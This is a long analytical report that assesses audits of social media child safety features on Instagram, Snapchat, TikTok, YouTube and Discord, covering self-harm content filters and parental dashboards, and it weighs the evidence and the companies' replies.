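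The anti-bullying tools performed poorly. One teenage account sent another a message that called the recipient a whore and told her to kill herself, and Instagram neither hid the message nor warned either user. A separate tool was supposed to make people reconsider hurtful comments before posting. It did nothing when a tester wrote "you are so ugly and stupid", an example from Meta's announcement of the tool.

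Other features worked. Quiet Mode muted notifications, requests to loosen a teenager's settings went to a parent for approval, and Restrict silently limited what another user could do. The researchers called Restrict a good feature but complained that teenagers couldn't give a reason for using it. Reasons might have helped Instagram identify someone whom many users were restricting.

Meta told the Associated Press that the research misstated how the tools work and did not reflect how millions of parents and teenagers use them, according to WORLD's *Instagram unsafe for teens by design, report says*. The second objection is fair about frequency, because the testers never measured how often real teenagers receive such messages, but it doesn't rebut the finding that a warning failed to appear for Meta's own example.

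About three weeks after the findings came out, Instagram announced that Teen Accounts would follow PG-13, the American film rating that warns parents some material may be unsuitable for children under 13. By default, teenagers should see roughly what such a film might contain, and no one under 18 can leave this setting without a parent's permission. This is stricter than the original rule, which let 16- and 17-year-olds decide for themselves. Meta also offered parents an even stricter setting and a way to report posts they think teenagers shouldn't see. Meta now describes the accounts more loosely, as "inspired by 13+ content settings".

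Béjar doubted that a film rating suits the risks on Instagram. He told Hendrix that much of the eating disorder material he had looked at was people talking about their bodies or sharing recipes, and that all of it seemed PG-13 to him. A film rating assesses one work at a time, but the danger here may come from seeing hundreds of similar posts in a row. Edelson objected that Meta had given parents no reason to expect the new filter to work better than the ones that had just failed.

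### The 2026 audit of four platforms

Edelson then led a wider audit, *Broken, Buried, or Missing*, for the Cybersafety Research Center, a joint initiative of New York University and Northeastern. The audit tested 86 features that Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube had promoted. Testing ran from December 2025 to June 2026, according to i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?*, and the results came out on 29 June.

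They opened some accounts with children's birthdays and others for adults aged 25 or over. They used these to test three situations, described by Duffy, in *More than half of social media child safety features aren’t working*:

- a young person using the app normally, to see whether the feature ever appears
- a teenager trying to get round the feature
- an adult trying to get past the limits on messaging minors

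A feature passed only if it worked as described and a child could realistically find and use it. The audit covered only tools that act directly on a young person's account or that the young person can turn on. It excluded parental controls.

Of the 86 features, 35 passed and 51 failed. Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* reports that nine of the failed features were missing, meaning the researchers could not trigger them even by following the company's description. Another 34 were broken because they either did not work or were trivially easy to get round, and 12 of those were also buried in the settings. The remaining eight worked but were buried.

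| Platform | Features tested | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapchat | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| Instagram | 29 | 19 | 66% |
| YouTube | 22 | 12 | 55% |
| TikTok | 24 | 12 | 50% |

The rates are the ones Duffy gives from the audit, and the numbers of failures are calculated from them. A chart on Northeastern's news page shows 20 failures for Instagram and 10 for YouTube, but the chart's failures add up to 50 instead of 51. Its YouTube figure would also mean a failure rate of 45%, whereas Engadget's *Half of social media child safety features don't work, report claims* gives a rate of 50% or more for every platform. The ranking deserves little weight in any case, because a different verdict on just one of Snapchat's 11 features would change its rate by nine percentage points.

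The two audits don't show whether Instagram's tools improved between 2025 and 2026. In 2026, 10 of its 29 features passed, or 34%. In 2025, the pass rate was 17%, or 36% if tools rated yellow count as passes, but that test also included parental controls.

The messaging tests had mixed results. Instagram now blocked adults from starting a conversation with a child who did not follow them, but if that child wrote first, the adult could reply without limits or warnings. On Snapchat, an adult account could find a child's account and send it messages. The Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing* reports "no restrictions" on this. According to Duffy's more detailed account, the child saw the messages after accepting the adult's friend request. Having to accept the request is a barrier, but a weak one if the app gives the child no reason for caution, and Snapchat gave none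 in the test.

### Why simple rules passed and bullying tools failed

The features that passed included Instagram's private accounts and TikTok's version for under-13s, which lets children watch videos but has no search or messaging. Every tool against bullying and other harmful behaviour between users failed on all four platforms. One in three tools against compulsive use, such as break reminders, passed.

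Edelson told Northeastern University that the lessons from the successes were to make the safest settings the default and to take a risky service away from the youngest users, rather than try to "build a fence or a guardrail around it".

Both kinds of protection are also much easier to build than a bullying filter. Instagram can make an account private using only the age it already has on record, without interpreting what anyone writes. TikTok's youngest users have no inbox, so they can't receive a cruel message in the app, however the sender spells it.

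An anti-bullying tool has to reliably recognise cruelty in ordinary language. Many of the tested features compared text with a list of blocked terms, so a misspelling was often enough to defeat them. In 2025, Instagram's caption warning appeared when a tester typed an insult, but not when the tester wrote "hate" as "h8" and replaced another word with a Spanish one. Some of the prompts only ask users to reconsider, so users can still post abuse even when the tool detects it.

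Better software could catch the misspellings, but bullying that depends on context is harder to detect. According to Fairplay, more than 90% of the comments and other content that users had reported for bullying broke none of the platform's rules. In half of the most severe cases, the words looked harmless or even friendly to a reviewer who didn't know the people involved. A filter that checks only the text would have the same trouble, and a stricter one would block normal conversation.

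Safety tools can fail even when they are on by default. In 2025, Instagram's sensitive content control was on by default at its strictest setting, yet all eight of the content tools got a red rating, partly because Instagram's search filters were easy to evade. Defaults work best when they enforce a simple rule about who may see or message an account, but they are still weak because they depend on the age recorded for the account, which may be wrong.

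Passing the audit also doesn't make a product good for children. *When Kids Mode Isn't For Kids* (Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues, 2025) found that 83% of the videos on the main feed of TikTok's under-13 version were not child-directed under US children's privacy rules. Most of these may be harmless, since a cooking video for adults would count, but the researchers also found some inappropriate ones. They warn that a version with so little for children may push them towards the ordinary app. Removing messages and search protects children from strangers only while they stay in the restricted version.

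### How far to trust the failure rates

Both audits give every feature the same weight. In 2025, the ability to pin a friendly comment counted as much as the block on messages from adult strangers. Béjar compared the result to a car with 50 airbags in which "the ones around the driver don't fire". Some faults counted more than once because Meta had announced similar protections several times. Fairplay recorded the flaw with Stories under both a 2021 announcement and a 2024 one. It also listed the launch of Teen Accounts in the European Union as a separate item, while noting that this added no new safety feature. The 64% is a share of announcements, so the share of protection that teenagers lost could be higher or lower.

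The 2026 failure rate falls from 59% to 50% if the eight features that were only buried count as successes. It falls to 44%, or 34 of 77, if the nine missing features are also excluded, assuming the testers never met the right conditions for them to appear. Some of those 34 failures probably also depend on a judgement about design. For example, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok let young people snooze a reminder to take a break. The auditors say this defeats the purpose, while Meta and YouTube say the feature works as intended.

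Using only a few test accounts weakens some findings more than others. If one message from an adult account gets through, that is enough to show that a block can fail. A missing warning may be due to a slow release, a fault that day or a condition the testers didn't know about. Instagram's caption warning, for example, did not appear in March 2025 but did in July. The Take a Break result is harder to interpret because testers found neither the setting nor any prompt to turn it on, but Mosseri later testified that it had become a default in late 2024.

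Meta used a version of this argument in 2026. It told Duffy that the auditors may have seen no warning screens over sensitive posts because no sensitive posts appeared in their feeds, which is plausible. It also said the bullying prompt was missing because Instagram does not show it when the two users follow each other. This explanation is less reassuring. The tool may have worked as designed in the test, but the design exempts classmates who follow each other, and they are surely among the people most likely to bully a teenager.

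The funding gives some reason for caution because Heat Initiative, a nonprofit that campaigns to hold technology companies accountable for child safety, supported both projects. Edelson also worked on both, so the second is not an independent replication of the first. Béjar said he had brought in campaign groups because he believes only regulation will improve matters. Cybersecurity for Democracy did not help write the 2025 appeals for new laws and has a policy of not endorsing legislation.

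Any bias is less likely to have affected the observations themselves, because for several of the main examples the companies dispute only the interpretation. Meta accepts that an adult can reply to a teenager who writes first, but says that writing first shows the teenager wants to connect. That may be true when the teenager writes to a coach or a cousin, but a teenager who writes to a stranger whom Instagram recommended may still need a warning.

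Snapchat said many of the findings came from testers deliberately bypassing its protections, which it called "not representative of the typical user experience". This is a sound argument about how often harm occurs, but a much weaker response to the messaging test, because a block on adult strangers is meant to stop the unusual adults who try to get past it.

TikTok said its internal review had confirmed that its features work as intended, and offered to help the researchers understand the app. YouTube pointed to its parental controls and said that 84% of parents who had used its supervised accounts agreed that the tools gave them confidence. The audit hadn't tested those tools, and the 84% figure measures parents' confidence rather than children's safety. The companies have a point about the omission, since Meta and YouTube say that children can't dismiss a time limit that a parent has set.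 Families who use parental controls may therefore have stronger protection than the audit recorded.

Meta called the 2026 audit "fundamentally flawed" and said that teenagers in Teen Accounts see less sensitive content, have less unwanted contact and spend less time on Instagram at night. These claims could be true even if two-thirds of the tools fail, because a few strong defaults on millions of accounts could outweigh many weak tools. But Meta's statement to Duffy included no figures.

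In 2025, Fairplay listed figures that regulators should request, such as the share of teenagers to whom Instagram had recommended unwanted sexual content in the past week. Such data can reveal failures that test accounts miss. According to Fairplay, Meta once estimated that fewer than 1% of users report their harmful experiences and that only 2% of those who do report get help. By these estimates, at most two of every 10,000 people with a harmful experience get help from Instagram, even if the report button works.

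## Filters for self-harm and eating disorder content

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old British girl, died by suicide in November 2017. In January 2019 her father, Ian Russell, spoke publicly about the material she had viewed on Instagram, and the next month Instagram banned graphic images of self-harm. Since then, Instagram and other platforms have added several kinds of filter for self-harm and eating disorder content. Later tests suggest that Instagram has improved at blocking searches but not at controlling what it recommends. Findings conflict on whether children's accounts are shown harmful material less often than adults' accounts.

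### The inquest and the tools

In 2022 a coroner found that harmful content on social media had made a "more than minimal" contribution to Molly Russell's death. The inquest heard that she had seen 2,100 posts about suicide, self-harm and depression on Instagram in her last six months, according to the Molly Rose Foundation's *Suicide and self-harm content still recommended ‘at industrial scale’*. The foundation, which Ian Russell chairs, campaigns for stronger online safety laws.

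That is almost 12 posts a day, so a filter that hid half of them would still have left about six. Many of the posts that the foundation counts as harmful, such as videos about hopelessness, are dangerous mainly in large numbers, so a rule about what a single post may contain will usually miss them.

Platforms now use five main tools:

- Removal takes a post down. Moderators respond to users' reports, and classifiers (software trained to recognise a type of material) look for posts that nobody has reported.
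- A search block returns no results, or fewer, for words on a list.
- A blur or warning screen covers an image until the user taps it.
- Reduced recommendation leaves a post up but keeps it out of the feeds that the platform's software chooses.
- A help link directs someone who searches for or posts about self-harm to a helpline or advice.

In April 2023 YouTube banned videos that promote eating disorders, give instructions or show behaviour that viewers could imitate, and it age-restricted other videos on the subject. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested the policy in *YouTube's Anorexia Algorithm* (2025) and concluded that YouTube was not enforcing it effectively.

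The wording of a warning screen may affect how well it works. In 2022, Marchant, Lewis and colleagues surveyed 5,294 people, 95% of whom had a history of self-harm, for *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*. About 64% said they would be very likely to open a post with a general content warning, but only 15% said so if the warning mentioned self-harm. People may not do what they predict, though. A meta-analysis the paper cites found that warnings rarely lead people to avoid material and don't change how they react to it.

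### What Instagram removes, and the 99.7% figure

The Danish organisation Digitalt Ansvar (2024) tested whether Instagram removes self-harm posts. It set up ten profiles, five registered to under-18s, and had them follow and comment on one another. The profiles shared 85 images and videos in four weekly rounds, each more explicit than the last. The group staged the material with practical effects and kept the profiles private so that no real user would see the posts.

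Instagram removed none of the 85 posts. It sent no warnings and offered no help, even to the under-18 profiles. The last round contained 20 posts showing severe self-harm. If Instagram normally caught one in five posts like these, the chance of all 20 staying up would be about 1%, assuming it judged each one independently.

Digitalt Ansvar then ran the still images through a classifier trained on self-harm material. It flagged 31 of the 81 images, or 38%, including 14 of the 16 most explicit. The group concludes that Instagram could find such posts but doesn't make it a priority. The test shows that software can recognise many of them, but the group reports no test of the classifier on harmless pictures. A company scanning billions of images would need to know how often it flags those by mistake.

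The group also tested friend suggestions. It created two more profiles with a stated age of 13, and each followed one member of the self-harm network. Instagram then recommended all the other members to both profiles.

Digitalt Ansvar contrasts its findings with Meta's claim that it finds and restricts 99.7% of self-harm content before a user reports it. Both can be accurate because Meta calculates this rate only from posts it has acted on. Suppose users share 10,000 images that break the rules, and Meta removes 2,991 that its software finds and nine that users report. Meta's rate would be 99.7%, although 70% of the images would still be up. Members of a private self-harm group also have little reason to report each other, so posts that the software misses there may never be counted.

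Platforms also have to file their moderation decisions with the European Union. The Molly Rose Foundation's *How effectively do social networks moderate suicide and self-harm content?* (2025) analyses 12.2 million of these decisions from September 2023 to April 2024, in a category that includes eating disorders. Pinterest made 74% of them and TikTok 24%, while Instagram and Facebook made about 1% each. A high count can mean good detection or a large amount of harmful material, so these shares don't show which platforms miss the most.

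The filings are more useful for checking the worldwide totals that Meta publishes voluntarily. The foundation estimated the EU's part of those totals from its share of users. In the first quarter of 2024, Instagram's EU filings contained only 8.5% of the expected number, and Facebook's 7.6%. Different counting rules might explain some of the gap, or Europeans may post less of this material, but a more than tenfold difference is large enough to justify an outside audit.

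According to the filings, about 94% of TikTok's decisions concerned content posted the same day, compared with 67% of Facebook's. A sixth of the content that Facebook acted on had been up for at least 100 days.

### Blocked words and suggested searches

The Molly Rose Foundation has audited Instagram twice, in *Preventable Yet Pervasive* (2023) and *Pervasive-by-design* (2025). By the second audit, users could no longer search for any of the hashtags from the first. Among the most popular posts with hashtags linked to self-harm and depression, the share that promoted or glorified suicide or self-harm fell from 13% of 564 posts to 5% of 460. A fall that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the two samples may not have used the same hashtags. The total share of posts that the foundation considers harmful hardly changed, from 48% to 47%, because most of the harmful posts were about misery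 and despair.

Users can get around a list of blocked words with misspellings, codes or other languages. In *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, Xue, Corso and colleagues (2025) found that TikTok sometimes blocked youth accounts from searching for a restricted word in English but returned results for its Italian equivalent.

A platform's own search suggestions can also help users get around its list of blocked terms. In the 2026 audit of four platforms, testers using a child's account began typing the name of a restricted subject into Instagram, and the app suggested misspellings that could get past the restrictions, according to Egypt Independent. Suggestion software typically learns from what other people search for. If Instagram's does, the app can start recommending a misspelling once enough people use it to avoid a block.

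TikTok had a similar fault in a feature that should stop minors from searching for material about disordered eating and self-harm. Northeastern University reports that TikTok suggested such searches to a teenage test account, including phrases from communities that promote anorexia. Laura Edelson's team said these were TikTok's own recommendations and "not phrases we went looking for". The Social Science Research Council adds that the account had already searched for eating disorder content.

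The test therefore shows that TikTok can lead a teenager who has searched once to more extreme material, but not that it suggests these searches to teenagers with no interest in the subject. A teenager with an eating disorder is more likely than most to make that first search.

The finding also fits evidence from 2025, when the foundation found that TikTok placed AI-generated search prompts beside recommended videos and that some of the prompts led to extreme material about suicide and self-harm. According to Engadget, The New York Times said it could replicate the 2026 findings.

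Search filters can avoid this failure. The 2026 audit rated YouTube's restrictions on search content a success, but it gave a failing rating to the feature that directs young users to help.

### What the feeds recommend

Recommendations are harder to control than searches, because the user doesn't have to type anything that a filter could block. For its 2025 audit, the foundation used accounts registered as a 15-year-old British girl. The accounts had engaged with posts about suicide, self-harm and depression earlier in the research. In May and June 2025, testers watched 300 consecutive recommended videos on Instagram Reels and 342 on TikTok's main feed. The foundation classed 97% of the Instagram videos and 96% of the TikTok ones as harmful.

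The definition of harm is broad, as the figures for Instagram show. A video could fall into more than one category.

| Recommended Reels that | 2023 (100 videos) | 2025 (300 videos) |
|---|---|---|
| promoted or glorified suicide or self-harm | 13% | 8% |
| referred to suicide methods | 14% | 20% |
| referred to suicidal or self-harm thoughts | 55% | 44% |
| expressed intense depression or despair | 99% | 97% |

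Instagram introduced Teen Accounts between the two audits. The foundation credits them with changing the mix of harmful videos, but the evidence for this is weak. The first sample had only 100 videos, so chance could plausibly account for any of the changes in the table, including the apparent rise in references to methods. Videos in the same feed also resemble each other, so the samples are less informative than their size suggests.

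The 97% figure is for a feed after the user has shown an interest in the subject, and the foundation says it doesn't represent what a typical child sees. It is better evidence of what children at greatest risk see. Molly Russell's feed contained a lot of this material, and a filter that works only for teenagers who never look at it would not have protected her.

A feature meant to give children more control may have exposed them to more harmful content. Ofcom, the British regulator, asked platforms to let children give negative feedback on recommended posts. Instagram and TikTok added that option, but they also let children ask for more of the same. Testers could give positive feedback on posts about suicidal thoughts, and the apps then displayed a message to expect similar content for the next 30 days. The foundation accuses the companies of gaming the rules. They may have built one button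 for all subjects, but they could have disabled positive feedback on posts about suicidal thoughts.

Surveys give a better idea of how many ordinary teenagers see such posts. The foundation also surveyed nearly 2,000 young people shortly before Britain's child safety duties took effect in July 2025. Half of the girls had seen harmful content about topics such as suicide, self-harm or eating disorders in a single week, according to The Independent's *Half of girls exposed to harmful content online* (2025). The survey relied on self-reports and also counted posts about feeling hopeless.

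### Whether a minor's account sees less harm

Teen settings should show a 13-year-old less harmful material than an adult sees. Three studies have tested this by scrolling through recommended videos on accounts set to different ages. The studies count many kinds of harmful material, from violence to gambling, so they are only indirect evidence about self-harm filters.

Eltaher, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues had people label 3,000 videos from YouTube, Instagram and TikTok (*Protecting Young Users on Social Media*, 2025). Xue and colleagues collected more than 7,000 TikTok videos in Italy and used an AI model to classify them. Saffari and Pierri collected 36,971 TikTok videos in France, Italy and Sweden and had a different model label a sample (*Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, 2026).

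| | Eltaher and colleagues | Xue and colleagues | Saffari and Pierri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | 10 | 20 | 36 |
| Labels | People | GPT-4o, from video descriptions | Gemini 2.5 Flash, from eight frames and text |
| Harmful, age 13 | YouTube 15%, TikTok 7.8% | 2.3% (median account) | 24–28%, depending on country |
| Harmful, adult | YouTube 8.2%, TikTok 5.7% (age 18) | 3.4% (median account, just over 18) | 23–49%, depending on country (age 19) |

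Eltaher and colleagues conclude that younger accounts get more harmful videos, and get them sooner. On YouTube, the first harmful video reached a 13-year-old's account after about three minutes. But each of their percentages comes from 300 videos viewed on a single account. The gap between younger and older accounts on YouTube is larger than chance would normally produce in samples of that size, but the gap on TikTok is not.

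The researchers also ran a second pair of YouTube accounts that made some searches between bouts of scrolling. In that pair, the 13-year-old's rate was 8% and the adult's was 8.3%. The two 13-year-old accounts differed from each other about as much as the first one differed from the adult account it was paired with, so age probably doesn't explain the difference in the first pair. The researchers had also chosen YouTube's least restrictive parental settings, and they rated most of the harmful videos as low in severity.

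Xue and colleagues concluded instead that TikTok showed adults and minors similar content. They used software to score the toxicity of the comments under each video from 0 to 1, and the median was 0.03 for both groups. These scores measure how polite the comments are, but a video that promotes self-harm can have friendly comments. When one adult account and one minor account searched for risky subjects, GPT-4o flagged 28.4% of the adult's results and 27.9% of the minor's.

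However, GPT-4o's labels were poor. Three people checked 100 of the videos by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on only 59% of those it had labeled harmful. They judged 26 of the 50 videos shown to adults harmful, but only 15 of the 50 shown to minors, which suggests that TikTok's age settings have some effect. The sample is small and half of it came from searches, but it is better evidence about the videos than the comments are.

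Bad labels tend to hide differences of this kind. Suppose that 10% of minors' videos and 20% of adults' videos are harmful, and that a model catches 60% of harmful videos and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. It will report 15% for minors and 20% for adults, which halves the real gap. More generally, if the model makes errors at the same rates for both groups:

measured gap = real gap × (share of harmful videos caught − share of harmless videos flagged)

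Saffari and Pierri checked their model more thoroughly, comparing four models with native speakers' labels on 300 videos. The best had a Cohen's kappa of 0.42, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They then applied that model to about 6,000 videos sampled from the collection and got 5,227 usable verdicts. The model refused to judge about 1% of videos, often the most explicit, so the results probably understate the amount of the worst material.

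In December 2025 and January 2026, Italian accounts aged 13 had a harm rate of 27.9%, and those aged 19 had a rate of 48.6%. Sweden's rate rose from about 24% to 38% between the same ages, but France's stayed near 23% at every age. Italy's pattern had changed by April, when the accounts aged 13 and 16 had rates of 34–44% before they made any searches, while the older accounts were below 25%.

The study's most useful step was to separate two kinds of material that a single harm rate combines. TikTok allows some of it for adults, such as sexually suggestive videos, and bans the rest for everyone. In Sweden, adult-only material made up 8.6% of what TikTok showed to 13-year-olds' accounts and 24.5% of what it showed to 40-year-olds' accounts. Banned material was no rarer for minors, and the 13-year-olds' accounts in Sweden had the highest rate of all, at 15.1%.

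This would help explain why studies of "harm" disagree. An age setting can hide material that TikTok has classed as adult-only, but not a video that TikTok has failed to recognise as a violation. TikTok bans content that promotes self-harm or eating disorders, so how much of it gets through depends on detection, and the age setting gives teenagers little extra protection.

Searching removed most of the difference between age groups. When accounts of all ages searched for risky subjects, including eating disorders but not self-harm, 35–56% of the results were harmful. Adult-only material made up 24–35% of the results for 13-year-olds' accounts, close to the adult figures. After the searches, the rate of harmful content in the feeds soon returned to roughly its earlier level. The foundation found feeds full of harmful videos because its accounts had engaged with such posts over months, so a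 brief search may affect feeds much less than repeated viewing does.

### TikTok's under-13 mode

In TikTok's American version for under-13s, a third-party service helps choose the videos, instead of TikTok filtering what everyone uploads, and children can't search. Figueira and colleagues labelled 1,471 recommendations by hand, which included 485 different videos. Nine of those videos (1.9%) were inappropriate for children, including some with sexual content or swearing.

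That is far below the rates for 13-year-olds on ordinary TikTok in two of the three studies, even though "inappropriate for children" is a stricter standard than TikTok's rules. The comparison is rough because the countries, dates and methods differ. But a harmful video that goes unrecognised will get through a filter, whereas it enters a preselected collection only if someone chooses it.

The drawback is a narrow and repetitive service. About a quarter of the videos appeared more than once, which gives children another reason to move to the ordinary app. A small collection would also suit teenagers poorly, because they use these apps to follow friends and news.

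### The cost to people in recovery

Stricter filters can harm the people they are meant to protect. Many people who self-harm use social media to find support or record their recovery, and filters can misclassify images of healed scars as images of self-harm. In a survey by Marchant and colleagues, 1,027 people rated the experience of having a post removed because it showed scars. About 58% called it extremely harmful and another 31% called it harmful. In the team's focus groups, people described warning screens over school prom photos with visible scars.

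The same survey also contains a strong argument for filters. About 83% of respondents had seen self-harm content they hadn't searched for, and 77% of those with a history of self-harm said such content had led them to injure themselves more severely. Respondents split almost evenly on whether the 2019 restrictions had made social media safer, with 49.8% saying yes. Only 35% said the changes had affected what they saw, while 79% thought restrictions could make someone feel bad or isolated.

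The volunteers were mostly young women and girls, some recruited through a register for self-harm research, so these percentages don't describe users in general. They are better evidence that over-blocking seriously harms some of the people most at risk. Meta's 99.7% figure also leaves out this harm, because wrongly removed recovery posts count towards it just as correct removals do.

Better ranking might reduce both problems. The Integrity Institute's *Why Is Instagram Search More Harmful Than Google Search?* describes a Google search for the name of an eating disorder, where almost all the top results came from medical organisations. When limited to Instagram, the search still returned good material from clinics and charities, which Instagram could have ranked first. Doing so would help people who search for the illness by name, without hiding the subject from those who want support. It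 would do less for a teenager who searches with a coded phrase, because clinics and charities rarely use those phrases.

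## Parental dashboards on Instagram, Snapchat and Discord

Filters miss much of the harmful material on social media, so companies have also given parents dashboards to monitor their children's activity. Instagram and Snapchat introduced theirs in 2022, and Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, did so in 2023, all while under public criticism. In early 2024, fewer than 1% of minors on Snapchat and Discord had a parent linked to their account. Instagram's share was below 10% at the end of 2022, and Meta has since reported growth without giving the starting number of families. There is also little evidence that the dashboards make children safer.

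### What parents can see and change

In March 2022, Instagram released the tools for parents that it had promised before Adam Mosseri's testimony to Congress. According to Meta, parents could see how much time a teenager spent on the app, limit that time and block the app during chosen hours. Instagram also notified them when the teenager reported an account or a post.

Snapchat's Family Center opened in August 2022. KSL's *Snapchat rolls out option to let parents see who their teens are* connects it to the Facebook whistleblower's disclosures the previous autumn, after which Congress questioned executives from several platforms, including Snapchat's parent company, Snap. Fortune (2022) reported that adults over 25 could see a teenager's friends and whom the teenager had messaged in the past week, and could report abusive accounts anonymously. They couldn't see the messages or pictures, and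 Snap only later let them see time spent on the app. Snap reasoned that parents usually know who their children's friends are but "don't eavesdrop on their private conversations".

Discord's version, also called Family Center, opened in mid-2023, not long after NBC News had described "explosive growth" in child sexual exploitation cases involving the service. Parents can see which communities their child has joined, which friends the child has chatted with and how much time the child spends there each week, according to NBC's *Fewer than 1% of parents use social media tools* (2024).

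These dashboards work only if both the parent and the teenager set them up. On Snapchat, the parent must open an account and send an invitation, which the teenager can refuse. Instagram's supervision also starts with an invitation, and Discord requires the two to connect their accounts. Asking for consent respects teenagers' privacy, and a teenager forced into supervision might open a second account. But a teenager has a strong reason to refuse if an adult has persuaded them to keep a conversation secret.

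Parents' control over settings varies more between platforms. On Instagram, supervising parents decide whether a teenager under 16 can loosen the default settings. Snap's chief executive told the Senate in *Questions for the Record for Mr. Evan Spiegel* (Spiegel, 2024) that teenagers could change their default Snapchat settings without a parent's consent. Snap was then planning to let parents see those settings.

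A list of contacts is weak protection against the kind of exploitation NBC had reported on Discord, because parents learn of a conversation only after it has begun. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, objects that adults can lie about their age on Discord, so a parent who sees an unfamiliar username can't tell whether it belongs to a classmate or an adult posing as one.

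The early dashboards also gave parents little insight into what the apps recommended. The Star's *Social media offers parents more controls. But do they help?* (2022) criticised the new tools for rarely dealing with the algorithms that push endless content at teenagers. Meta partly addressed this in May 2026, when it let supervising parents see the full range of topics that shape a teenager's recommendations on Instagram. It has also extended supervision to its chatbot, where parents can see topics but not conversations, according to *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026).

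Meta went further in its settlement with the states, promising a feed without recommendations. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* that the feed is due in December 2026 and that supervising parents will be able to make it the default. However, users who opt into it can still open the recommended feed.

### How many families use them

After a January 2024 hearing on child sexual exploitation, senators asked the companies in writing how many minors had a parent linked through these tools. Snap and Discord gave numbers. Discord's figures come from its chief executive's answers in *Questions for the Record* (Citron, 2024), except for the number of American minors, which NBC reported.

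| | Linked teenagers | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapchat, February 2024 | About 400,000 | 60 million daily users aged 13–17 worldwide | About 0.7% |
| Discord, February 2024 | 15,500 | About 2.7 million monthly US users under 18 | At most 0.6% |

Both shares are probably too high. Snapchat has more teenage users in a month than in a day, and Discord's linked accounts may include teenagers outside the United States. Even if every linked Snapchat account were American, the share would be under 2% of the more than 20 million American teenagers cited in *Testimony of Evan Spiegel* (Spiegel, 2024). Discord's figure is low partly because its dashboard had been open for only about half a year.

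Discord also disclosed that about 278,000 American minors had changed a default privacy setting during 2023, around a tenth of the 2.7 million and 18 times the number with a linked parent. Citron didn't say whether they had made their settings stricter or looser.

In January 2024, anonymous sources familiar with the matter told The Washington Post that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision at the end of 2022. Only a single-digit percentage of the parents involved had adjusted their child's settings, according to the passage quoted by Social Media Today. Together, these figures mean that fewer than one in 100 teenagers on Instagram had a parent who had changed their settings. The Washington Post also reported that Meta's own child safety experts had long warned against relying on features that so few people used.

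When the senators asked Meta for its number, Meta (2024) replied that over 90% of American parents and teenagers who took up supervision were still using it 30 days later. A month is too short to show whether families keep using it. If a tenth of them dropped out every month, only 28% would remain after a year, although people who quit a tool often do so early. Meta also reported that 99% of the teenagers placed in the stricter content setting by default were still in it a year later.

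In May 2026, Meta announced in *New Supervision Tools Give Parents Insights Into Their Teen’s Algorithm and More* that the number of American teenagers under supervision on Instagram had more than doubled in a year. It gave no starting number or percentage, so the share of teenagers under supervision could have grown from 2% to just over 4%, or from 9% to just over 18%.

Meta presents the increase as a sign that families find the tools useful. But Instagram's stricter content rules of late 2025 also gave 16- and 17-year-olds a new reason to enrol, because their parents can let them loosen the setting only if supervision is enabled. Some families may therefore have signed up to remove a restriction. Meta could settle the question by publishing how many newly supervised teenagers have looser settings than before.

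Surveys give much higher figures than the companies' records. Ipsos (2023) found that 29% of parents whose children used video- and image-sharing apps said they used parental controls on them. The survey figures may be higher because parents count controls on the phone itself, or a setting they changed once and forgot. Some probably also say yes because it sounds responsible. According to Fortune (2025), the Family Online Safety Institute surveyed parents about controls on devices and concluded that "adoption remains low". TikTok paid for part of that research.

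### Why uptake is low

Many parents don't think they need the tools. In the Ipsos survey, 60% of those who didn't use parental controls said they trusted their children to make good decisions, 29% didn't know about the controls, and 13% considered them ineffective. Better advertising could reach the 29%, but most of the others have already decided against the controls.

Talking to teenagers about social media is more common than using a dashboard. Pew Research Center's *What parents say about their teen's uses of social media* reports that 85% of American parents of teenagers talked with them about it in autumn 2025. For each of TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat, about four in ten parents or more also thought their teenager spent about the right amount of time on the app. Parents who see no problem have little reason to set up a dashboard, though some are surely mistaken about what their children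 encounter.

The work involved discourages other parents. Parent Zone, a British organisation that advises families about digital life, reviewed eight services for *Are online safety tools giving us false hope?*. Its staff needed an average of 79 minutes per service to turn on every safety tool, or about ten and a half hours in total. Few parents would want every tool, and linking one account takes much less time. But 29% of the tools had changed within a year, so parents may need to check their settings again.

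Each extra child or app adds to parents' work. A family with two teenagers who each use five apps from different companies has ten dashboards to link. Parent Zone's *More Tools, Less Control* adds that parents can't tell when a company last updated a tool, which makes it hard to know whether their old choices still apply.

Meta now lets parents send one invitation for Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and its virtual reality service. This should help, but it doesn't cover Snapchat or Discord. Meta told the senators that supervising many apps was difficult and argued for a law requiring app stores to get parents' approval for downloads. Such a law would spare parents some repetition and move part of the responsibility to Apple and Google. But it would only help parents decide whether a teenager may have an app, not what happens once the teenager is using it.

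In an Australian survey commissioned by Snap, parents of 13- to 17-year-olds were less likely to use parental controls than parents of younger children, according to Mediaweek. A likely reason is that older children want more privacy and often know the apps better than their parents do. This is a problem for the dashboards on Instagram, Snapchat and Discord, which all have a minimum age of 13.

### Whether supervision reduces harm

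Few families use the dashboards, and it is unclear whether the dashboards protect those that do. When the senators asked Snap for research on how well its parental controls worked, Spiegel listed focus groups, feedback from users and experts, and surveys of how safe people felt and what parents thought of Snapchat. None of these compared how often supervised and unsupervised teenagers came to harm.

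Such a comparison would be hard to interpret because families choose whether to use a dashboard. Stoilova and colleagues, whose review *Do parental control tools fulfil family expectations for child protection?* found only one before-and-after study, report that use of parental controls depends on the ages of parents and children, their digital skills and how involved the parents are. These factors can affect a child's safety with or without a dashboard.

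Suppose that 10% of teenagers with closely involved parents have a serious problem online in a given year, compared with 20% of other teenagers, and that only the involved parents turn on a dashboard. Supervised teenagers would be half as likely to have a serious problem even if the dashboard did nothing. If parents instead turn it on mainly after something has gone wrong, supervised teenagers will have more problems than others, and a useful dashboard will look harmful.

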